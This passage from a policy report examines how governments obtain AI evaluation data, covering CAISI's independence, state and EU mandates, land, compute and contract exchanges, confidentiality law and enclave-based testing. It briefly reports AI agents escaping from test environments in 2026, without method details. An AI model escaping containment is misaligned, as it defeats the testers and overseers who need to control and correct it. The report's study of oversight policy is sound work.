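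The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only and that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every developer. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank more sympathetic to the administration's technology policy, reached much the same conclusion in June. Their strongest evidence is that, two weeks after Anthropic lost its newest products, OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked. OpenAI said that a limited launch was the quickest way to a full one, which is consistent with it expecting worse treatment if it refused.

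The licensing argument has limits. The government acted against Anthropic because of a reported flaw in its safeguards, not because the company had withheld data. A separate legal dispute between the administration and Anthropic over the company's work for the Defense Department may also have influenced the decision. No developer is publicly known to have refused testing under the framework, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did.

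After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the testers, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The developer thus offered both evaluation data and computing power, whereas most proposals for an exchange assume that the government will offer computing power to get the data. Some of these promises extend work that Anthropic was already doing, so the controls can't account for all of them. Even so, the government appears to have got more from a threat than it had from its offers of advice, and it didn't need to spend anything.

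If the government would restrict the models of a developer that stayed out of the framework, the framework is effectively a mandate. But it would lack most of a mandate's advantages, since companies can't read a law that sets out their duties or appeal to a court that has to apply it. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the lesson for developers is that officials can suspend their main products with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen.

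### Who CAISSI answers to

CAISI had been useful to developers partly because it was separate from the officials who might act against them. That separation began to disappear in autumn 2026. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the agency, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the agency.

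In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently started asking CAISSI staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the agency. CAISSI had already lost two directors that year. The first left within days of his appointment in April and the second resigned a few months later, so the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, was running both.

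The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it pointed to the president's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned, and said he would ensure continued US leadership. An official had earlier told The Information that the October move was related to coordination problems. That is plausible, since several departments had dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer, and officials had given contradictory accounts of the results. Some people also think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money, which it needs.

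Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so a developer that tells CAISSI about a weakness may now have to assume that it is also telling the people who could delay the model's launch. CAISSI could not hide the source of a finding, as NASA does for pilots, because officials would easily guess which of five companies had built the model. But it could promise to withhold certain findings, or to pass them on only after the developer has had time to fix the problem. Moving CAISSI's staff under the officials who make the decisions makes such a promise hard to believe.

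Critics quoted by the Associated Press have almost the opposite worry, that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example, but outsiders would struggle to find one while the agency publishes nothing. The agency also has no permanent director, which leaves it badly placed to resist pressure. Both worries could be justified, since an administration might use results that nobody else can check to be harsh to a developer it dislikes and gentle to one it favours.

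If CAISI published a summary of each evaluation on a fixed schedule, as the NTSB does for accident investigations, officials would find it harder to bury a bad result or exaggerate a minor one. Developers would lose some privacy, though leaving out names, as the British do, would limit the loss.

### The case for compulsion

The voluntary system gives the government no right to data that a developer wants to hide. This became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a nonprofit that studies AI law, said voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use their models internally. In September, Trump instead asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact.

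Existing mandates differ widely in what they require. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which would have addressed the main objection of vendors in the GovAI Coalition.

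But SB 53 doesn't give California access to the models. The state reads developers' reports and can't run its own tests, so the mandate provides less evaluation data than CAISI's voluntary agreements do. Its penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. A developer that expected to lose $500 million if a serious problem became known would be far better off paying the fine, although reporting should lead to a much smaller loss because the reports are confidential.

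The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is enough to change what it does. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers well.

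Three major AI proposals were before Congress at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

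Critics mainly object to requiring government approval. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that industry standards should emerge from experience and be shaped by the people who build AI systems. It expects a licensing regime to adapt slowly and to become a "competitive moat" around established companies, which can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups can't. It also says heavy regulation in the EU has delayed products and discouraged investment.

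This objection is serious for the MONitor Act but much weaker for incident reporting. A duty to report an escape from a test environment doesn't delay any launch, and SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. Avoiding legislation also wouldn't stop large companies from being protected against competition. The September letter accused the voluntary framework of protecting them too, and a statute's requirements are at least public, so start-ups can read them.

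Not all developers side with the critics. After its dispute with the government, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. The request may be sincere even though equal rules would suit a company that had already accepted most of the burdens and wanted its competitors to carry them too. A published law would also have protected Anthropic in June if it had required the government to give reasons and allowed the company to challenge them.

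The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write such protections. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It proposes allowing temporary restrictions but requiring the government to disclose them, letting companies challenge them in court, and possibly letting Congress overrule them. These limits would make cooperation less risky for developers, because a finding could no longer lead to an unexplained suspension with no obvious way to appeal.

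A law could force developers to hand over their models, but testers would still need their cooperation, because testing goes faster when the people who built a model answer questions, as OpenAI's staff did in Washington. The law would also need an agency that can use what developers hand over. On $10 million a year, CAISI would have trouble testing every model that these bills cover, let alone placing evaluators inside each company. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the federal government will depend mostly on the access that developers agree to give.

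## Offers of compute, land, contracts and lighter rules to AI developers

Governments already give AI developers land, computing time, contracts and lighter rules, but rarely ask for evaluation data in return. The US government came closest in January 2025, when it made model testing a condition of leasing federal land for data centres. The next administration cancelled the policy 190 days later, before the Energy Department had invited any bids.

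### A proposal to trade resources for visibility

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 study by Stix and colleagues of how companies use their own models internally, lists what a government and a developer might each give. The government might provide physical protection for data centres, a dedicated team to assess threats, priority help during an attack, emergency power, land, regulatory exemptions and faster permits. In return, the developer would give officials a report on each powerful new model before company staff began using it, along with the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards in place, and the rules on who inside the company could use the model. If the model might threaten national security, the developer could also supply a safety case and help the government plan for a disaster.

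These data are near the top of the ladder, and officials would get them early enough to act. But the proposal is only about a page long, and Stix and colleagues don't discuss how much electricity a developer should receive for a test result, or what happens if the developer delivers late.

They also suggest that officials could veto some of a developer's decisions when the stakes are high. A developer would have to include this in L, its loss from a serious finding, because a veto could stop it using the model that keeps it ahead of competitors. Officials who want candid reports would probably do better to leave the veto out of the exchange and, if they need that power, get it through a law.

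One advantage of security help over the other privileges is that it has to fit the model, so a developer that hides a dangerous ability gets worse protection without any official having to punish it. Energy and land are just as useful to a developer that hides everything, so someone has to check the evaluation data the developer delivers and be willing to act if it delivers none.

### Federal land with testing attached

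President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites, hold a competition and announce winners by June 30. The winners could apply to lease the land for data centres capable of training the most advanced models. The data centres were meant to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

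Tenants had to pay fair market value for the land, cover the cost of environmental reviews and any new transmission lines, and buy enough new clean power to match what they used. The government mainly offered speed, through suitable sites near existing power lines and a plan to finish the permits by the end of 2025. If a data centre brought in $10 million a day and a tenth of that was profit, opening six months earlier would be worth about $180 million, close to the $205 million that the careless developer needed in the earlier example.

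In return, any company that owned or operated one of these data centres had to sign a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, the agency that became CAISI, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The memorandum would cover every model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, and its purpose was to assess national security and other significant risks. Companies also had to work with the government to regularly assess the national security implications of models developed there. They had to follow security standards for protecting their models and report who their investors were.

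This qualifies as an exchange. The departments were supposed to include these terms in every lease, so a company that rejected them could not lease the land but could still build on private land.

But "facilitate" is vague, and the order set no minimum level of access, no timetable for tests and no penalty for a tenant that signed the memorandum and then did little. The officials drafting the leases could have added all of these or accepted a memorandum without them.

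The duty also fell on the company that owned or operated the building, which might not be the developer. The order explicitly let one company own a data centre, another run it and a third do the work inside. A landlord can't hand over a model that belongs to its tenant, so the government could have made its offer to the wrong party, as it did with the automated vehicle proving grounds. A clause requiring owners to impose the same duty on their tenants would have solved this.

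A developer could also have kept its most sensitive models out of reach by running them elsewhere. This weakness is limited because the memorandum covered any model that merely ran at the site, so the developer would have had to give up using its newest data centre for those models.

### Land without testing

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. By then the Energy Department had asked for comments on 16 possible sites. The next day, officials announced which sites they had chosen, and in September they began inviting bids, according to a timeline from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration. No developer had the chance to accept or reject the testing terms at those sites, so the order is evidence that a government can design an exchange of land for evaluation data but not that developers would agree to one.

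The replacement, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers more benefits with fewer conditions. A data centre can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The possible benefits include loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and federal land. None of the conditions concern model testing. Any agency that now wants to trade land for evaluation data would have the same problem as AV STEP.

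Federal agencies still attach conditions to land. In one round of bids, the Energy Department asked for cybersecurity, sustainability and compatible data systems, MeriTalk reports. The administration, whose priority is to build quickly, could argue that testing terms would scare off bidders or slow construction.

In November 2026 the Army offered companies 25-year leases on parts of nine bases, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). It will consider proposals for a power plant, with or without a data centre, but will discard any proposal for a data centre alone. A developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

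The Army is therefore trading the use of its land for electricity, which its bases need. The officer who manages the land has no use for a report on whether a tenant's model can help make a pathogen. Agencies that control land will probably ask for evaluation data only if the president or Congress orders them to, as Executive Order 14141 did.

One of the Energy Department's projects has reached lease negotiations. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose Amentum, a government engineering contractor, to develop a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). The announcement lists safety and security evaluations among the approvals the project still needs, but doesn't mention testing the models that will run there. Because Amentum isn't a leading AI developer, a testing term would have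 to bind the data centre's tenant as well as its owner.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact under which AI developers police themselves. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord calls on developers to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have both an internal team and a hired outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

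On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, despite local opposition. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) covers the pact and the expansion together, which raises the question of whether one was given in exchange for the other. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which sounds like a bargain.

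The accord is a goodwill pledge, though a more detailed one than most, and the terms that the White House has made public don't include a bargain. Trump backed data centres in general, and there is no sign that Microsoft or Amazon, which didn't sign, will find it harder to build them. The accord doesn't entitle the government to any evaluation data either, because the auditors report to the company's own board.

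In December, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before the auditor has examined any models.

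The government could still link the accord to land leases. Bids for the Army's sites close on January 18, 2027, and the Army could refuse to sign a lease unless the developers using the site let CAISSI read their auditors' reports. Developers could easily supply these reports, which should exist anyway. But the condition would also give them a reason to choose an undemanding auditor, so CAISSI would need some say in the choice.

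### Computing time and government data

Public computing programmes have usually asked for some kind of openness, but not for safety tests. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, gives researchers free access and lets companies take part if they commit to publishing their results. A company could meet this condition by publishing how accurately its model reads X-rays, without ever testing whether anybody could misuse it.

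The main US programme is the National AI Research Resource pilot, in which the government and 26 companies and nonprofits pool computing power for researchers, teachers and small businesses. Nagar and Eaves estimated in August 2025 that the pilot had the equivalent of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol that summer, has 5,448 chips of a slightly newer kind.

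Leading developers work at a much larger scale than the American pilot. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Even if each were no faster than an H100, the whole pilot would add only 0.5% to that computing capacity. The planned data centre at Savannah River would also be far larger than the pilot. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a 1-gigawatt site could run roughly 700,000 of them, or 140 times the pilot's capacity.

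Public computing time therefore gives governments little influence over the companies whose data they want most. It can attract universities, start-ups and national companies trying to catch up, and South Korea has used it to evaluate the last group. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models and lent them advanced chips, on condition that they be evaluated about every six months. Teams that do badly lose their support.

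The Korean government carried out that threat in January 2026, when it dropped two of the five teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Officials decided that Naver had relied on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba and so had not built its model independently, as required. The teams delivered their models, officials examined them, and support stopped for those that fell short, which is how an exchange with instalments should work. But the scores, which came from benchmarks, experts and users, mainly reflected how well the models worked. The same arrangement could include tests for dangerous abilities, and losing the chips would matter to a team that couldn't easily rent replacements.

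A government could also lend chips that can be used only for safety testing, so the developer couldn't use them to speed up its AI development. Testing an agent thoroughly can take a lot of computing time, and a start-up that can't afford it has no results to share. The loan would help the developer produce the data as well as reward it for sharing.

Government data may be a better offer for the largest developers, because they can't buy it elsewhere. The Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI, is meant to share federal datasets with universities and companies. Representatives of 24 technology companies, including Anthropic and xAI, met officials about it in December 2025, and companies signed memorandums of understanding at the end of the meeting, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. Officials could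 have asked for evaluation data in those memorandums, but nothing public indicates that they did.

### Contracts

A government can refuse to buy AI from a developer that won't share its test results. This leverage seems considerable, since governments are large customers and some developers have been willing to give up almost all immediate revenue to win their business. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their main products to US federal agencies at $1 for the first year, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents per agency.

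So far, the US government has used its leverage as a buyer to get fairly basic documents. A December 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies buying large language models to obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users and a way to report problems. Agencies can ask for more, including details of evaluations. A vendor that refuses to provide the basic documents shouldn't get the contract.

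But the large developers publish most of these documents anyway. The memorandum also carries out Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", so the additional information is mostly about political bias, not hacking or biological weapons. The order directs officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other sensitive technical data. Government buyers are therefore likely to receive data from the bottom of the ladder, much like the factsheets that vendors give to local governments.

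CAISI agreed in 2026 to work with the General Services Administration, which negotiates many federal purchases, on evaluating AI that the government might buy. This may lead to more demanding tests, which could help buyers who don't know what to ask for. It could also help CAISI, because a developer that wanted to sell to every federal agency at once would have a commercial reason to cooperate with its testers. There is no public sign yet that a developer would lose a contract for withholding an unreleased model from CAISI.

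The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available test of how far the government's buying power can influence a developer, although it was not about evaluation data. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026, it demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

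On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with every company that does defence work. Anthropic sued and said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

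The contract alone was unlikely to change Anthropic's mind. Even if paid in a single year, the full $200 million would have been less than 2% of the $14 billion in annual revenue the company was then reporting. The supply-chain designation was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic still refused. The government also had an alternative, as OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

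Anthropic's refusal does not show that developers would resist similar pressure to share test results. It objected on principle to two uses of its model, but it had let government testers examine its models for more than a year and might have easily accepted a request for more data. The more worrying effect of the case is that it made government contracts less attractive. Anthropic ended up much worse off than if it had never sold anything to the Pentagon, and other developers may reasonably ask whether a contract gives officials a way to make demands that aren't in it.

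A government could reassure developers by stating in the contract what data it wants and limiting the penalty for refusal to the loss of that contract. This would weaken the threat but make developers more willing to sign.

### Sandboxes and signatories

The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* contains the proposal that most clearly links lighter rules to data. It recommends regulatory sandboxes in which researchers, start-ups and established companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools while committing to share data and results openly. Regulators such as the FDA would run the sandboxes, with help from NIST. The plan doesn't specify which rules regulators would relax or which results companies would have to share. Whether a sandbox is worth joining depends on those details, and open sharing would deter developers willing to show their failures to a regulator but not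 to a competitor.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025, would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of federal rules that hold back its AI product. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years. The applicant would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them, and report certain harms within 72 hours.

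The waiver would probably be more valuable to a company that makes medical or financial software than to a leading developer. No federal law requires developers to test general-purpose models before release, so there is little to waive. The government would also learn little about the dangerous abilities of the underlying model, because the data would only cover how one product performs under one set of rules.

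European sandboxes have the same limit but a firmer legal basis. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide at least one. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the regulator writes a report on the trial, which the company can use to help show that its product complies with the law. The regulator can publish the report only if the company agrees.

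Spain started early, choosing 12 AI systems for a trial in 2025. Its AI supervisor later drew on the trial to publish guides to complying with the Act. These guides are better evidence of a sandbox's value than the investment that British financial start-ups attracted, because other companies can use them. But they don't show whether the 12 systems became safer.

The EU offers developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they meet their existing duties under the AI Act if they sign its code of practice. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may consider their commitments when setting fines. Companies that don't sign have to prove their compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

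In return, signatories with the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law.

The privilege is small, only a simpler relationship with the regulator, but most of the leading Western developers accepted it. The mandate behind the code explains much of this, because a developer that declines must still obey the Act and do more work to show that it does. In the participation condition, M provides most of the incentive, so B can be small. The list of signatories doesn't prove that the code changed anyone's behaviour, because several signatories already published safety frameworks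 and model reports.

### Britain's memoranda

Britain has agreements with AI developers that cover both data and privileges without making one conditional on the other. Its technology department signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three cover the use of AI in public services or science, as well as cooperation with UK AISI.

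OpenAI's memorandum covers possible investment in British data centres and government use of its models. It also says that the company and UK AISI will share more technical information. Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models and said it would build an automated laboratory in Britain. Its expanded partnership with UK AISI includes sharing access to its models, data and ideas for safety research.

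These agreements aren't legally binding. Nothing in them suggests that OpenAI would lose government business if it gave UK AISI less information, or that UK AISI would lose access if the business went elsewhere. As a result, British officials can sign them quickly, and a dispute about a hospital contract is less likely to interrupt safety testing.

The combination still creates pressure in both directions. A minister who hopes a developer will build a large data centre has a reason not to complain when that developer gives testers only a few days with a new model. UK AISI's position would be stronger if its access had its own written terms, including a minimum testing period, that officials negotiated separately from investment.

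### Favouritism, large companies and regulatory capture

Officials could easily use privileges for AI companies as political favours. The Straits Times reported that some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee a combined $25 million. Brockman was also at the White House for the accord. None of this shows that a donation bought a privilege, and officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 despite its donor connections. But if officials can choose who gets land or power, the public can't easily tell whether they chose a developer for its data or its connections.

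Open competition is the usual remedy. Executive Order 14141 required the departments to invite bids publicly, consult the attorney general about the effects on competition, and consider whether a bidder was already getting another federal site. At least one winner was supposed to be a group of small or medium-sized organisations, if such a group submitted a good enough joint bid.

These rules would have made it harder to favour a friend, but small companies would still have been at a disadvantage. Bidders had at most 30 days to respond and needed enough money to build an enormous data centre, which few small companies could raise even together. The current order's $500 million threshold also disadvantages small companies, although projects can qualify in other ways.

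Governments want data from the leading developers, so an exchange is likely to favour large companies that are already ahead. Privileges such as cheap power or free computing time would help them stay there. Excluding these companies would avoid this problem but defeat the purpose of the exchange.

The government can limit the damage by choosing privileges carefully. If it charges the full market price for land, as Executive Order 14141 did, the tenant gets speed but no subsidy. Better protection against foreign spies doesn't directly make a developer's products cheaper than a competitor's. There may be only nine Army bases on offer, but an agency could avoid choosing a winner by giving faster permit decisions to every developer that supplies the data. Reporting would still be more expensive for small developers relative to their size, but government testers could reduce that burden by running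 the tests for them.

Executive Order 14141 required tenants to plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small companies on equal terms. The requirement excluded capacity dedicated to training advanced models, so a developer that used the whole site for training might have had almost nothing to share.

Publishing the terms also lets outsiders check them. Anyone could see that "facilitate" was vague in the conditions of Executive Order 14141, but the framework that followed Executive Order 14409 is unpublished. The government should also publish who received each privilege and whether the promised data arrived, which it can do without publishing the data itself. If the Department of Transportation had done this for its proving grounds, it would have had to admit within months that the scheme had failed.

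Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because an exchange that works gives the government a stake in the developer's success. Under Executive Order 14141, tenants would have had to give the government access to their models for national security work, where appropriate, at no more than market rates. An official who relied on a model for intelligence analysis, or a department that had spent years planning a data centre, might not welcome a report that the developer's model was unsafe.

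Separating the office that grants the privilege from the one that tests the models gives some protection. Executive Order 14141 assigned land leasing to the Defense and Energy departments and evaluations to the AI Safety Institute. Recent changes move toward combining these roles. According to news from October 2026, CAISSI's senior officials would report to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. If they do and Congress passes the SANDBOX Act, the same director would oversee the testing of AI models and decide which companies get waivers.

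If one office collects the data and another grants the privileges, the second must also act reliably on what the first finds. If CAISSI found that a developer at Savannah River had refused to hand over a model, but could only complain to the Energy Department, the department would be reluctant to close a 1-gigawatt data centre over a missing report, and the developer would know this. NNSA plans to lease the site in phases, so a lease could require CAISSI to certify before each new phase that the developer had supplied all the data it owed. The certificate would cover only whether the data were complete, not what they showed, and the department could not start the next phase without it.

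## Keeping shared data confidential and checking that it is true

Before CAISSI could certify that a developer had supplied all its data, someone there would have to read the data. Each extra reader might notice a missing test, but might also leak the data. If each reader has a 20% chance of spotting an omission and a 1% chance of leaking, going from one reader to ten raises the chance of catching the omission from 20% to 89%, and the chance of a leak from 1% to nearly 10%. The first few readers help most, since the tenth adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of detection and almost 1 point to the chance of a leak. This assumes that readers spot omissions independently, which is doubtful if they all work in the same office.

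Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models shows what a single outside reader can add. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that the wording "roughly two" would have told readers more.

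The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Where the data could end up

A careless conversation can leak information to a competitor. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer supplied an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by a codename. This secrecy also prevents colleagues who aren't involved from pointing out mistakes in the test.

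A foreign intelligence service is more likely to break in. An agency or evaluator that stores data from five developers is a more attractive target than any one of them. METR (2026) describes two incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for running public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Testers who work on the developer's own machines avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen.

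Encryption doesn't protect shared data from public-records requests, lawsuits or sharing between agencies, because in each case the government itself hands over the data. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse where companies and officials can exchange information about software vulnerabilities, and Ropes & Gray warns that someone might subpoena what companies share there.

Other agencies may worry developers more than the courts do, given how the Commerce Department responded to the report on Fable 5's safeguards.

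### What US law protects

The broadest protection is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the government how much individual shops earned from food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

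The court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential, so a careful developer would get one in writing. Even then, the exemption covers only information that an agency obtains from someone else, so if CAISI tests a model itself, the score may not be exempt unless releasing it would reveal something the developer had supplied. The exemption also applies only to requests from the public. It doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit, and it gives an agency no authority to keep information from Congress.

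A 2002 law on critical infrastructure gives stronger protection to a narrower set of data. If a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of infrastructure such as power grids, the department must withhold it from public-records requests. Opponents can't use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit if the company made it in good faith, and officials can use it only for limited purposes. Results showing that a model can attack industrial control systems might qualify. Results about pathogens would be less likely to qualify, and a report sent only to CAISI would go to the wrong department.

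A more serious problem for exchanges is that the 2002 law doesn't treat information as voluntary if a company submits it as a basis for a licensing or permitting decision. If a government offered faster data centre permits in return for security tests, the tests could therefore lose their protection. Computing time or threat warnings would be safer privileges to offer for this kind of data.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as descriptions of an attack or a security flaw, and measures to defend against them. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing this information properly, exempts the information from public-records laws, and bars regulators from using it to penalise a company's lawful activities. Ropes & Gray says the Act may cover information given to the new clearinghouse, but advises companies to check that what they share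 qualifies. A software flaw a model discovered would probably qualify, but a general assessment of how often the model deceives its users would not.

Developers can't count on the Act lasting as long as a multi-year agreement. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November. An extension passed in early 2026 set a new expiry date of September 30, 2026, so a company that wants to rely on the Act must now check that Congress has renewed it again. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected.

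The Act's record also suggests that legal protection is not enough to keep companies sharing. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system for exchanging threat indicators. In 2024, the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the liability protection hadn't changed. The number fell partly because a key participant stopped sharing over security concerns. A single large contributor can account for most of the indicators, so the figure doesn't mean that 93% of companies left. In the participation condition, the Act reduces the loss L but adds almost nothing to the reward B.

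| Law | What it covers | Public-records requests | Lawsuits | Use by other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption 4 | Confidential commercial information obtained from a company | Agency can refuse | No protection | No limit |
| 2002 infrastructure law | Voluntary reports to Homeland Security on infrastructure security | Agency must refuse | No direct use in civil cases | Limited purposes only |
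| 2015 Act, while in force | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Agency must refuse | Protects the act of sharing | No penalties for lawful activity |

Congress wrote none of these laws for AI evaluations, whereas the FAA's Part 193 covers exactly the voluntary reports the agency wanted. A developer that supplied biological test results would have little protection beyond Exemption 4 and whatever its contract promised.

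### Testing a model without seeing it

Some tests can run without either side revealing its secrets. The method uses a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, even from the computer's owner. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, ask it questions, mark the answers and release only the scores. Both sides read the code.
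2. The computer starts the program inside the enclave. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the code, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer controls.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.
4. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends its questions the same way. Only the approved program can unlock them.
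5. The program runs the test and releases the scores, along with fingerprints of the model and the questions.

The evaluator never sees the model, and the developer never sees the questions and so can't train future models to answer them. An agency could also publish the fingerprints without revealing anything about the model or the test.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in a pilot it described in 2025. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it tested the basic procedure more than whether the procedure would work on a leading model. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues ran standard safety tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same year.

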